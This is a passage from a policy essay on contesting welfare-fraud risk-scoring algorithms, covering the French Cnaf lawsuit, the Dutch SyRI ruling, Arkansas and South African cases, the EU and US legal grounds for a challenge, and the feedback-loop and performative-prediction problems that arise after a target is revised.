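The lawsuit also began with a request to the agency. Fifteen organisations asked Cnaf's director to revoke the decision to use the scoring system. He did not reply, and French law treated his silence as a refusal from 16 September 2024. The claimants challenged that refusal in October 2024 before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, as case 498440. Amnesty International (2024) published the application in English. The request gave the claimants a general decision to challenge, so they did not need to find a household that had suffered from one particular check.

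La Quadrature du Net, a French digital-rights association, is the first claimant. Ten more organisations, including unions and European campaign groups, joined in November 2025. They want the court to end the scoring rather than order a different target, so a complete victory would not oblige Cnaf to start looking for underpayments.

The claimants also argue that the score is an automated decision, which EU data protection law restricts. Cnaf replies that inspectors decide, citing a table in which 37% of the highest-scoring files went unchecked for a year. It adds that a check only obliges people to answer an inspector's requests. La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en réplique*, a brief of December 2025, uses the same table to show that the share of people checked rises with the score, from 28% for scores between 0.6 and 0.7 to 54%, 60% and 63% in the next three bands. The working group's minutes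 also support the claimants, since they describe checks of the top 1% of scores as almost exhaustive. The table and the minutes can both be correct if many more than 1% of files score above 0.9. Together they make it hard to believe that the score has little influence.

The arguments about discrimination come closer to challenging the objective. In October 2025 Cnaf gave its committee an internal study of the people with the highest 5% of scores. According to La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations*, filed on 30 January 2026, single parents, particularly women, were over-represented in this group under both the old and new models. Low-income households, households with unemployed members and households with a non-EU national were also over-represented. Cnaf had excluded gender and nationality from the variables at the outset, but this did not prevent the over-representation.

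Cnaf told the court that its own study was neither reliable nor significant. The claimants in the case answer that the study covered all benefit claimants in 2024, and that most groups' share of the highest scores matched their share of the checks that inspectors carried out. This is strong evidence about the old model but weaker evidence about the new one, because inspectors had not yet used the new model and the working group doubted that the gap between scores and checks would stay the same.

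The Defender of Rights, an independent French authority that deals with discrimination, sent the court its observations on 3 October 2025. The claimants quote its conclusion that Cnaf had not given enough information to establish that the extra checks on protected groups were necessary and appropriate. It also concluded that Cnaf had not shown that there was no indirect discrimination. La Quadrature du Net (2026), in a public statement, said this confirmed serious discrimination. In the quoted passages, however, the Defender of Rights finds only that Cnaf has failed to justify the difference. That failure still matters a great deal if the law requires Cnaf to justify it, which the two sides dispute. Cnaf argues that the burden of proof shifts only when there are identified victims, but its own working group recorded that Cnaf has to show that its models do not discriminate.

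Cnaf mainly argues that finding overpayments and paying the right amount are legitimate aims, and that it needs a ranking because its staff is limited. It adds that the model scores households with no income lower than those with small, irregular incomes, and that a random draw would check the former more often. These points reasonably support some form of targeting, but Cnaf has to defend this particular target, and a court deciding whether it is "necessary" may compare it with other ways of reaching the same aim. Cnaf declined in November 2025 to test another target, so it has little evidence that the present one imposes no more of a burden than it has to. The committee's unsuccessful request may therefore be useful in court.

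The claimants' argument about direct discrimination is broader. They say it occurs whenever the model raises a score because of a characteristic linked to a protected ground, such as family situation or economic vulnerability. Cnaf answers that it needs these facts to calculate benefits. The claimants reply that calculating a benefit treats nobody worse, whereas selecting people for a check does. That is a good distinction, and it means that whether people are treated worse depends largely on the model's objective. If the same facts moved a household up a list for letters about money owed to it, the household would have little reason to object.

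### A new model in the middle of the case

On 15 January 2026 Cnaf published the code and coefficients of its new model. Its press pack, *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026), presented the algorithm as more transparent. Five days later, the claimants say, Cnaf was still telling the court that it had to keep the code of the current version secret. The code it published contains details missing from the published note. La Quadrature du Net found, for example, that the variable for students and inactive children applies from the age of 16.

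Publication also complicated the case, because the claimants had challenged a refusal to withdraw the old model, and the offices had been using a new one since January. On 28 January La Quadrature du Net asked for the old model's code, which it had still not received. It also added a fallback request asking the judges to repeal the refusal from 1 January 2026, because of the new model, if they found that it had been lawful when Cnaf made it. Other challengers should plan for a change of model from the beginning, because an agency that replaces its software every few years can leave them arguing about a system no longer in use, while the new one keeps the same target.

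The Conseil d'État told the parties that the written phase would close at the end of January 2026, and La Quadrature du Net expected a public hearing in the spring. The arguments above are the parties' and not findings by the court, so anyone relying on the case should look up the outcome under its number.

Some members of the Assemblée nationale have proposed a different remedy, an amendment that would make checks random unless there are signs of fraud, without regard to income, family situation or benefits received. If Cnaf had chosen its 166,000 checks in 2024 this way, about 16% would have fallen on single parents. About 30,000 checks would have found a large, long-lasting overpayment, and the other 136,000 would not. The working group thought Cnaf would find it hard to avoid a debate about random checks, because the Council of Europe has been urging governments to give up targeting models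 since 2017.

### Amsterdam's welfare clients

Amsterdam consulted the Participation Council, which represents the city's welfare clients, before testing its Smart Check model on real applications. The council opposed the model. According to an investigation by Lighthouse Reports and its media partners, council members distrusted the project from the start. They objected to scoring people who ask for help as possible cheats, and a fairer score would not have resolved that objection.

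The city had reweighted the training cases to make the scores fairer. In the 2023 pilot, however, the model was more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, and it did not prove better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate. The city abandoned the model that year.

The council got the result it wanted, but it is doubtful how much its objection contributed. The city stopped because the model failed the city's own tests of accuracy and fairness. If the model had passed, the council's objection would have been just as strong, but the city would have had much less reason to listen. The pilot clearly helped, because officials had said in advance what they hoped the model would achieve and could still realistically stop when the results came in.

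Cnaf also tested its new model from April to July 2025 and found it better than the old one. It measured the share of selected files with an overpayment of at least 600 euros over six months, and the average overpayment. A model that found more underpayments could not have scored well on those measures. A panel that wants to influence the objective should therefore ask to see the criteria before a pilot starts and propose at least one of its own.

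### When a panel can still change something

Cnaf appointed the French committee in March 2025, late in the choice of target, and was testing a finished model by April. Members saw the statistics on other thresholds in June, and by November changing the threshold meant starting again. The Caf say that Cnaf discussed the stages of construction with the committee, and the committee does seem to have influenced the monitoring, which was still undecided. Cnaf could most easily have acted on objections to the target before it coded the outcomes of the random files.

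Members also need alternatives to compare. The internal study compared the new model with the old one, with the checks that inspectors carried out in 2024, and with a simple selection of the 5% of files with the highest benefits. None of these used a different prediction target. Including a model that predicts lasting errors in either direction would have let members see who gains and who loses. Without that comparison, they could only ask Cnaf to speculate about the result and accept its view that testing it was too much work.

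Cnaf answered questions and published the answers, which is more than many agencies do. Members had also agreed that the minutes should record their differing opinions. But neither set of minutes includes a date for returning to the target or the evidence that would persuade Cnaf to change it. A panel could ask for a rule that the agency must reply in writing to any proposal about the objective and, if it refuses to run a test, estimate how many working days the test would take. Members could then challenge a claim that the test was "disproportionate" by disputing that estimate.

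Advising an agency is in some tension with suing it. Changer de Cap and the Ligue des droits de l'Homme have representatives on the committee and are also claimants in the lawsuit, and the claimants filed the internal study in court two months after the committee received it. Cnaf complained, and the claimants replied that nobody had marked the study as confidential and that anyone could have requested it. The claimants' argument seems stronger, but an agency in Cnaf's position may share less with its next committee. Members should agree on what they may publish before the first documents arrive.

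The next opportunity to change the objective in France may come soon. The working group called the 2026 model transitional, because Cnaf built it from files that predate pre-filled declarations, and the part for earlier months drops out in March 2027. A successor will need randomly selected files from after pre-filling began. Cnaf will have to decide which errors in those files to label as 1. Before it finishes that work, the committee can ask for a second column that marks uncorrected underpayments.

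## Challenging the objective before courts and regulators

A judge will intervene only if an agency has broken the law, whereas a committee member can tell the agency simply that its objective is poor. Most breaches concern something other than the objective, such as a wrong fact in a claimant's file or a safeguard missing from a statute. Depending on the legal ground, a successful case may cancel one decision, stop the whole system, or require the agency to choose its objective again.

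An ordinary appeal is normally limited to one decision, because the tribunal asks only whether the agency applied its rules correctly to one person. The five grounds below can extend a challenge beyond a single decision, though their details vary by country.

| Ground | Test | Useful evidence | Usual remedy | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy and proportionality | Does the system intrude no more than a legitimate aim requires? | The data used, the people burdened, a milder method that would work | The court stops the system or sets aside the law behind it | The objective, if another one would achieve the aim with less intrusion |
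| Discrimination | Does a neutral rule disadvantage a protected group without good justification? | Selection rates by group, results under another target | Compensation, or an order to end the practice | The objective, if it causes the disadvantage |
| Irrationality | Did the agency ignore something the law told it to consider, or lack sensible reasons? | The statute, minutes, rejected options | The agency decides again | The objective, but the agency may choose the same one |
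| No legal basis | Did the law allow the agency to do this for this purpose? | The statute and the written target | The system stops until the legislature acts | The objective, if it serves a purpose the law does not give the agency |
| Failure to consult | Did the agency announce the change and invite comments as the law requires? | The notice, letters to those affected | The rule has no effect until the agency repeats the procedure | The system, and the objective only if comments change it |

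### Evidence that fits each ground

Testing an alternative objective is most useful in a proportionality challenge. Suppose a benefit office recovers 10 million euros a year through 20,000 home visits, and a trial shows that another objective would recover 9.8 million through 12,000. The additional 8,000 visits recover only 200,000 euros, or 25 euros each, and the office would struggle to show that they are necessary. Without such a trial, the judge has nothing to compare the current objective with and will probably defer to the office.

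The same trial can support a discrimination claim if it shows that the other target would also narrow a gap between groups. Under European law, a neutral rule with an unjustified unequal effect is indirect discrimination, which is one of the claims in the pending case against Cnaf. In the United States, a constitutional equal protection claim requires proof that the government meant to discriminate. The racial gap in American tax audits would therefore not be enough to win a constitutional case, even though a simulation linked the gap to the choice of objective.

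Judges rarely overturn a decision for irrationality, so it is safer to argue that the agency overlooked something it had to consider than that its objective is foolish. If a statute requires an office to pay the right amount, and the minutes show that nobody discussed underpayments when choosing the target, the office has ignored part of its task. This argument would be harder to make against Cnaf because it has given reasons for leaving underpayments out.

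A ruling that a system lacks a proper legal basis can stop its use immediately, though perhaps only temporarily. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) describes a police data-analysis system in the German state of Hesse. In February 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down the law authorising it as too broad. Hesse amended the law later that year, and a civil rights group filed a new complaint in 2024.

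### What the Dutch court accepted about fighting fraud

SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*) let Dutch authorities link their files and pick out people to investigate for benefit fraud, tax fraud or breaches of labour law. The law allowed them to use 17 categories of data. Several civil rights groups, later joined by a trade union federation, asked The Hague District Court (2020) to end SyRI.

The state told the court roughly how SyRI scored people. Each risk indicator earned points based partly on its rarity, with rarer indicators earning more. Anyone whose total reached a cut-off became a potential hit for analysts to review. Rarity is a doubtful proxy for fraud, since someone with several lock-up garages, one of the examples in the case, may own a lot of old cars. But the state kept the indicators secret, so the claimants could not show how well the points matched fraud.

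The court applied Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. A state may interfere with private life only if the interference has a basis in law, pursues a legitimate aim, and is "necessary in a democratic society". To prove necessity, the state must show that there is a pressing social need, that the benefit and the intrusion are fairly balanced, and that no less intrusive method is available.

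Nobody disputed that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim. The claimants did dispute the pressing need, but the court rejected their argument, relying on the state's uncontested figures of 153 million euros in social security fraud and between 500 million and 1 billion euros in welfare fraud. It also held that the state did not have to prove in advance that SyRI worked, and that risk profiles are not unlawful in themselves.

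The claimants came closest to proposing a different approach when they argued that the authorities should demand better proof from applicants, to prevent fraud instead of searching for it afterwards. The court replied that they had not given enough facts to show that better proof would make SyRI unnecessary. A challenger who wants a court to consider an alternative should therefore bring an estimate of what the alternative would achieve.

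The court ruled against the SyRI legislation because its safeguards were inadequate. The judges could not check the indicators, how the state had validated them, or whether the model was biased. Possible bias mattered because the authorities had used SyRI only in "problem districts", where it might link fraud to poverty or an immigrant background. The law did not require the authorities to tell people they had been the subject of a risk report. Each participating body judged for itself whether its data were necessary, and no independent body reviewed a whole project in advance. The court called the use of SyRI "insufficiently transparent and verifiable" in its public summary, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*.

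The court ruled that the provisions on SyRI had no binding effect for the successful claimants and the people whose interests they represent. It left in place the separate provision that lets the agencies exchange data to fight fraud. It also refused to order the state to publish the risk models, because the claimants could request them through another procedure.

The ruling left the Dutch legislature free to pass a new law with the same aim and points, as long as it added enough openness and independent review. The ruling still helps critics of an objective, because they can dispute the indicators that a government has to make verifiable.

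### A formula that came back in Arkansas

For about 17 years, nurses at the Arkansas Department of Human Services used their professional judgement to decide how much help disabled people needed at home with tasks such as bathing, eating and taking medicine. Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people with low incomes, paid for the help. In 2016 the department switched to a formula. Software used the answers to a 286-question assessment to place each person in one of 23 tiers. The department had set the weekly hours for each tier, from six to 81. Nurses could not move anyone to another tier, even if they thought the result was wrong.

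By May 2016 the change had cut care hours for 47% of people in the programme and raised them for 43%. Whether the formula redistributed care fairly depends on who needs the hours most. The seven people who sued said that those with the most severe conditions had lost the most. Their own hours had fallen by an average of 43%.

They won a temporary order on the narrower point of notice. Arkansas law requires an agency to give 30 days' notice of a new rule and to state its substance or describe the issues. The department's August 2015 notice, in a 242-page packet, announced a merger of two programmes and a pay rise for carers. A letter to the people affected said, "You will continue to receive the same services". A trial judge found that the notice had probably failed to explain the change of method.

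To get a temporary order, the claimants also had to show harm that money could not repair. Louella Jones, who has cerebral palsy and multiple sclerosis, testified that after her care hours fell from 40 to 19 a week, she went without food and had to remain in soiled clothing. The judge also decided that the claimants did not need to use the department's own appeals first, because those would have been futile. The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld the temporary order in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017).

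The trial judge made the ban permanent on 14 May 2018, but it applied only until the department had adopted the method properly. The department responded with an emergency rule that used the same method, according to Justia's summary of a later ruling, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019). The judge held the department in contempt, but the Supreme Court overturned that finding by five votes to two, as Arkansas Online reported.

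A new final rule took effect on 1 October 2018, less than five months after the permanent ban. The judge lifted the ban after finding that the department had adopted the rule properly. The Arkansas Supreme Court dismissed the department's remaining appeal in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019) because there was nothing left to decide.

The case still helped people. Pi and colleagues report that the state replaced the formula with another tool in 2019, and that a 2023 settlement brought damages and required detailed explanations of future cuts. But no judge had to decide who should receive more or less care, and the court no longer objected to the formula once the department had followed the right procedure.

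### South Africa's search for income

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for people with no income and no other grant. In Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), the legal scholar Mark Gaffley explains that the system searched government databases and automatically examined applicants' bank accounts, and could count any deposit as income. This made deposits a proxy for having the means to live, even though a deposit can be a loan or money held for somebody else.

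The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022, while officials estimated that the target group was 18.3 million people. New regulations in April 2022 had also made applications online-only and moved the grant under a different law, so the bank checks may not account for the whole fall. In 2023, the think tank Institute for Economic Justice and the campaign group #PayTheGrants went to court, arguing that the regulations denied people help irrationally and unfairly.

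In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria agreed and declared several regulations unconstitutional, including those authorising the automated checks. It ordered the government to accept applications in person, raise the grant progressively and increase the income threshold in line with the cost of living. Roberts (2026), in *SRD grant system design has ‘ulterior purpose’ to exclude people*, reports that Judge Leonard Twala said the system's design had an "ulterior purpose" of excluding people.

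This ruling goes further than the Dutch and Arkansas rulings. The judge compared the purpose of the vetting with the purpose of the grant. His order on the income threshold would also change who counts as poor enough to receive it. The constitutional right to social assistance helps explain why he could do this. A claimant in a country without such a right would have to find a similar duty in a statute.

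The government appealed the High Court's ruling, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. Damons (2026), in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*, reported on 25 November that the court had still not given judgment. South African law normally suspends an order during an appeal, so the ruling may have changed little for applicants so far. The social development department has also delayed finalising its plan for a permanent basic income until the court decides, at the Treasury's insistence.

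*SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that at the hearing the challengers cited a database error rate of 33%, meaning people wrongly excluded, and said the agency rejected 99% of appeals. The two figures together are more worrying than the rejection rate alone, which could be high because the first decisions were right. If a third of those who appealed had been wrongly excluded, about 330 of every 1,000 appeals should have succeeded, but only 10 would have. One possible reason is that the appeal repeats the same check on the same data.

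The government's main objection was the cost. Damons (2026), in *South Africa*, reports an official warning that expanding the grant as ordered could cost up to 139 billion rand a year, compared with about 36 billion for paying 370 rand a month to the present eight million or so recipients. Judges are often reluctant to decide spending on that scale, and a challenge to an objective is more likely to involve it than a challenge to a single error. The appeal judges could uphold the order for in-person applications and overturn the one on the threshold, which would make the grant easier to apply for but leave the poverty test unchanged.

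### Rights in EU law

Article 22 of the GDPR generally forbids fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. A law can authorise exceptions if it protects people's rights, and the regulation's preamble mentions monitoring fraud and tax evasion as a possible reason for one.

The Hague District Court held that a SyRI risk report had a "similarly significant effect" on private life even if no investigation followed, because authorities could keep it for two years and pass it to the police on request. This gives claimants a partial answer to the usual objection that selecting someone for a check decides nothing, but the court did not decide whether a report was an automated decision under Article 22.

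Even a clear win under Article 22 might leave the objective unchanged. An agency could comply by having an official review each case properly before deciding, while the system still selected those cases using the same target.

The AI Act adds three provisions, whose dates depend partly on the postponement of the Act's rules for high-risk systems.

| Article | What it provides | When it applies | Main limit for a challenger |
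|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | Public bodies must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system | From 2 December 2027 | The body does not have to test another objective |
| 85 | Anyone can complain to a market surveillance authority about a breach of the Act | Since 2 August 2026 | Most duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet |
| 86 | A person can ask for an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision with serious effects | Formally since 2 August 2026, but probably of little use until December 2027 | There must be a decision about that person |

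The uncertainty about Article 86 exists because it covers only high-risk systems, and the legislature also postponed the rules that define them. The longer deadline for systems already in use and the exclusion of most tax-audit software also apply to Article 86.

The assessment under Article 27 must describe how the body will use the system, whom the system is likely to affect, what harm they might suffer, how people will oversee the system, and what the body will do if harm occurs. A claimants' group could use the assessment to ask whether the body considered people whom the system never selects, such as underpaid families.

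Benefit agencies may try to avoid these duties by calling their model a preparatory tool. The Act exempts some systems that only prepare a decision, but not those that profile people, and giving individual claimants a risk score is profiling. An agency would have a better argument that choosing whom to check is not on the list of high-risk uses, which names granting, reducing and reclaiming benefits. Until a court settles this, a complaint should describe both how the model ranks people and what happens to a benefit after a check.

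### A regulator that can open the file

A data protection authority can demand the agency's internal documents, which most claimants cannot do. Under the GDPR it can also order changes, ban the use of personal data for a particular purpose, and in many countries fine public bodies. A complaint costs the claimant nothing. If the authority does not deal with it or report on its progress within three months, the claimant can go to court.

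A case in Sweden shows how much pressure an inspection can create. The Swedish Social Insurance Agency used a machine-learning risk profile to choose which claims to investigate for temporary parental benefit, which is paid to parents who stay at home with a sick child. In November 2024, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet found that the system disproportionately flagged women, people with a foreign background, low earners and people without a university degree.

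The Swedish data protection authority, IMY, opened an inspection in June 2025. The agency stopped using the profile during the inspection, and IMY closed the case that November because the risks had ended. This was a real gain for parents, who were no longer selected by that model, and it came much faster than most court rulings.

But IMY did not rule on whether the profile had been lawful, or on whether the agency had chosen the right target. A later model could therefore use the same target without contradicting any finding. A complainant can ask the regulator to publish its findings even if the agency withdraws the system, and to find out what target any replacement will use.

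### Appeals against American federal systems

The White House Office of Management and Budget set different rules for American federal agencies in memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025. Under the memorandum, AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects people's rights or safety. People harmed by such a decision should have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. Agencies had until April 2026 to adopt this and other minimum practices or stop using the system, unless a senior official granted a waiver.

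The right to appeal concerns the harm to one person, so a reviewer could correct a benefit decision without considering the model's objective. An agency might also argue that a score used only to select a tax return for audit is not a principal basis for any decision or action. The memorandum's requirement to write an impact assessment relates more directly to the objective, because the assessment must state the system's intended purpose and expected benefit. A challenger can compare that purpose and benefit with the model's prediction target.

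The memorandum is an instruction to agencies and is unlikely to give anyone a right to sue. It also does not bind the states, so it would not have covered the Arkansas formula.

### What 43 challenges changed

Pi and colleagues studied more broadly what happens when people contest AI systems. They found 87 candidate cases in a public database of AI incidents, two earlier studies and news reports, and kept 43 in which identifiable people or groups had made specific demands of an identifiable organisation. One researcher coded every case and two others each checked half. The coder and reviewer disagreed about 12 cases, mostly because the reviewer had found further evidence, and settled these by discussion.

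Public-interest groups took part in 31 of the challenges and affected individuals in 26, often together. In 30 cases they objected to how an institution behaved, such as its secrecy or lack of oversight. In 24 they objected to the system's design, a category that ranges from a single variable to the whole definition of the problem.

The organisations usually resisted. They defended the algorithm as the right choice in 20 cases, avoided scrutiny in 16, denied responsibility in 15 and played down the harm in 15, and in nine they tried to restrict who could challenge them or where. Idaho did several of these things when disabled people challenged the formula that set their care budgets. It called the formula a trade secret, so the claimants argued instead that they had no fair way to dispute a cut. A 2017 settlement required a new tool, but in March 2025 a court found the state in contempt because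 it had still not complied.

Sixteen of the 43 outcomes include abandoning a system, and five include a technical repair. No category covers a changed objective, so any such change has to be found in the case descriptions. Ten cases concern public bodies that used or planned a scoring system for benefits, health care, children or schools. Challengers objected to the design in all ten. Seven cases ended in abandonment, two ended in repairs, and one is unresolved. The table shows what replaced the disputed system in five of the ten.

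| System | What the public body did | Change to the objective |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand surgery waiting lists | Dropped a score that partly used ethnicity and put clinical need first | Yes |
| British A-level grades in 2020 | Replaced the algorithm's grades with teachers' assessments | Arguably |
| Missouri Medicaid eligibility | Corrected the algorithm after outsiders reviewed it before launch | Unclear |
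| Houston teacher ratings | Agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not challenge | No, only the use |
| Jordanian cash assistance | Made minor adjustments and kept ranking households | No |

The clearest example is New Zealand's score, which was meant to reduce inequalities in health care and which a review had found ethically justifiable. Opponents called it discriminatory and persuaded the health service to give up that aim. Critics of supervisory systems may not have this kind of case in mind, but people can challenge an objective for doing too much for a disadvantaged group as well as for doing too little.

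None of the descriptions shows a public body keeping a model that selects people for checks but changing what it predicts. This may still happen, since the descriptions are short and a reported repair could include a new prediction target. One source was also a study of decisions to discontinue algorithms, so the sample probably overrepresents abandoned systems. The 43 cases can show what kinds of outcome occur, but not how common each one is.

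Pi and colleagues advise challengers to rely on procedural rights, so that the agency cannot confine the debate to technical matters such as accuracy. The Houston teachers and the Idaho claimants both won good settlements this way. However, an agency can often fix its procedure without changing the objective, as Arkansas did with its emergency rule.

They also found that institutions change course faster when a workable alternative is available. The British government, for example, was able to return to teachers' grades within days. Someone who sues over a missing consultation should therefore have another formula ready, with figures on who would gain and who would lose. If the case succeeds, the agency may have to invite comments again. In Arkansas, the new rule was in force less than five months after the permanent ban.

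## Checking whether a revised objective works

Suppose a benefit office loses a court case, or yields to its users' panel, and agrees that its model will look for underpayments as well as overpayments. A year later, its inspectors may still be visiting mostly the same households, for reasons unrelated to the wording of the new target.

| What goes wrong | How it happens | Record to ask for |
|---|---|---|
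| Gaming | Staff or claimants improve the measure without improving what it stands for | The size of each error corrected, and the errors that random audits still find |
| Old incentives | Managers go on rewarding money recovered | Staff targets, office rankings, appraisal forms |
| Ignored scores | Inspectors choose cases in their own way | Each case the system proposed, what staff did with it, and why |
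| Feedback | The model learns from the cases it selected | The number of checks in each group, as well as the number of finds |

### Gaming and old incentives

Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to lose its value once people treat it as a target. Suppose the office now counts every error it corrects, in either direction. Before the change, inspectors corrected 20 underpayments in 100 checks, averaging 500 euros each, so claimants received 10,000 euros. Afterwards, they correct 60 underpayments in 100 checks, averaging 40 euros each, mostly small slips that take minutes to fix. The count has tripled, but claimants receive only 2,400 euros.

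Counting euros instead would stop this, but it would give inspectors a reason to neglect small errors. Keeping one measure that affects nobody's pay or ranking is safer, such as the total error that random audits find in the whole population. If corrections rise for two years and that total does not fall, the office should explain why.

Random audits, like DWP's randomly selected requests for advances, show whether claimants are making fewer errors or have merely learned which answers lower their scores.

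Old incentives are easier to spot, because managers usually write them down. If the office still ranks its teams by money recovered, an inspector who spends a morning finding a 1,500-euro underpayment will get little or no credit for it, and will soon learn to skip such files on the new list.

The IRS uses its random audits mainly to estimate unpaid tax and wrongly paid credits, and to update the models that select ordinary audits. For tax year 2019, it began using AI to help choose the returns for this programme. GAO's 2024 review *Tax Gap* reports that officials planned to judge the new method by measures including its no-change rate and the average tax adjustment. These measures suit a search for unpaid tax but are a poor test of a sample meant to show how common errors are, because a low no-change rate may only mean that the sample contains too many people who made mistakes.

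### When inspectors ignore the list

Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied transcripts of meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where staff decided which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. Randomly chosen teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the child would be placed outside the home within two years. Among 207 reports, the researchers found only two decisions that a high score had changed. Staff dismissed middling scores as uninformative. When they disagreed with a score, they usually pointed to something it didn't reflect, such as an injury described in the new report.

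These results come from one county soon after launch, and staff had to discuss each report before looking at the score, which probably made it easier to stick to their first view. But a draft of *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2022) describes similar behaviour by restaurant inspectors in a pilot. Two algorithms picked restaurants with over 50% more violations than the inspectors' own choices, yet the inspectors were only half as likely to visit the algorithms' picks as restaurants they had ranked highly themselves. The published version (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2024) concludes that the inspectors were partly pursuing other goals of the organisation, but without improving the outcomes.

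Officials are sometimes right to prefer their own choices to an algorithm's. In Senegal, inspectors selected half of the year's tax audits and a risk-scoring algorithm selected the rest. *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) reports that staff were 17 percentage points less likely to carry out the algorithm's audits, which detected 47% less evasion. But *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang) found that 90% of the American bail judges it studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

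Officials do sometimes act on scores. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) evaluated a randomised trial with 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. When supervisors could see a score, more of the children at highest predicted risk received services or went into foster care, and there were fewer later reports of maltreatment.

A challenger therefore can't tell from the override rate alone whether staff are correcting the model or undoing the reform. An office could find out by making a random tenth of the proposed checks compulsory, which would show what is in the files that inspectors would otherwise have skipped. The office should judge the results by the revised objective, since an inspector who skips underpaid households will still score well on money recovered.

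### Runaway feedback

If inspectors follow the model's list faithfully, the inspections it selects supply the data for its next version. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this kind of loop with one police officer and two districts. Each day the software sends the officer to a district with a probability equal to that district's share of recorded crimes. Any crime the officer finds there adds to the district's recorded total.

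Suppose offending is equal, and the officer finds a crime on half of all visits to either district. District A starts with 60 records and B with 40, perhaps because the police used to patrol A more. On average, the records then grow like this:

| Patrols so far | Patrols in A | Patrols in B | Records in A | Records in B | A's share of records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
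| 100 | 60 | 40 | 90 | 60 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 600 | 400 | 360 | 240 | 60% |
| 10,000 | 6,000 | 4,000 | 3,060 | 2,040 | 60% |

The software never detects that the districts are the same, and the gap in records grows from 20 to 1,020. A single run will drift from these averages and then settle at a share drawn at random from a beta distribution set by the starting records. Here that is Beta(60, 40), which nearly always gives A between 50% and 70% of the patrols. If A starts with only three records and the other district with one, chance matters more, and A ends up with over 90% of the patrols in 27% of runs.

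Ensign and colleagues prove that if offending differs even slightly between two districts, say a crime on 11% of visits to one and 10% to the other, the first district eventually gets all the patrols. This can take a very long time. By a rough calculation, if both districts start with 50 records, the first would need over a trillion records before it received 90% of the patrols. It happens much faster if old records expire, as they do in real policing software. In simulations with data from Oakland, California, where each record had a 1% chance of disappearing after every round, the busier of two districts ended up with practically all the patrols within 1,000 days, although its estimated share of drug crime justified only 56.7% of them. Adding crimes that residents reported themselves reduced the distortion but did not remove it.

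As with the Dutch student grants, the number of cases found is misleading unless the agency also logs its checks. After 1,000 patrols, the officer has found 300 crimes in 600 visits to A and 200 in 400 visits to B, so the rate is 50% per visit in both.

The correction uses the same information to keep each new record only with a probability equal to the other district's share of patrols. The software keeps about 40% of the 300 new records in A, or 120, and about 60% of the 200 in B, also 120. A now has 180 records and B has 160, so A's share has fallen to 53%, and after 10,000 patrols it is close to 50%. An agency that does not want to discard data can keep every record and give less weight to those from visits that were more likely.

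Because the correction only filters the incoming data, an agency can apply it to software it bought and can't inspect. Ensign and colleagues did this with an implementation of PredPol, a commercial policing system, and its predictions then fluctuated around the right ratio. But the method assumes that officers are equally likely to notice an offence wherever they go, and it works only if every district has some chance of a visit. If inspectors work down a ranked list and never reach the bottom, no weighting can recover what is in the files they didn't reach. The corrected software also still targets drug crime, whether or not that is the best use of police time.

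### What a stable model proves

In the police example, the software changed the records but not the offending. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that change the outcome itself, which it calls performative. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Let *D*(*θ*) be the data that result when an agency uses a model with settings *θ*, and let *ℓ* be the loss function. A model with settings *θ*\* is performatively stable if

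*θ*\* = arg min over *θ* of E[*ℓ*(*z*; *θ*)], with *z* drawn from *D*(*θ*\*).

No other settings would have predicted better on the data produced by the model's own use, so retraining on that data returns the same model.

This may mean little, as a version of their coin-flip example set in a benefits office shows. Suppose that if every household had a score of 50%, the office would record an error for 70% of those with irregular incomes and 30% of those with regular ones. Households with higher scores get more demands for documents, and the office records a missed deadline as an error. The error rate therefore rises by two percentage points for every ten points of score above 50%, and falls by two for every ten below. The office retrains its model each year on the latest results.

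| Year | Irregular income: predicted | Irregular income: recorded | Regular income: predicted | Regular income: recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 74% | 30% | 26% |
| 2 | 74% | 74.8% | 26% | 25.2% |
| 3 | 74.8% | 74.96% | 25.2% | 25.04% |
| Eventually | 75% | 75% | 25% | 25% |

The model settles within a few years, and its predictions become exactly right. By then the gap between the two groups has grown from 40 points to 50, entirely because of the office's demands.

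A stable point guarantees only that the predictions suit the data they help to create. The errors may not be worth finding, the target may leave out errors it should include, and people may be no better off. Even the prediction error may not be as small as possible. In this example, predicting 83% and 17% would reduce the average squared error from 0.188 to 0.183, because these scores would push the groups further apart and make them easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, call this "steering". They compare stable points to echo chambers, since the data an agency sees there give it no reason to doubt the model.

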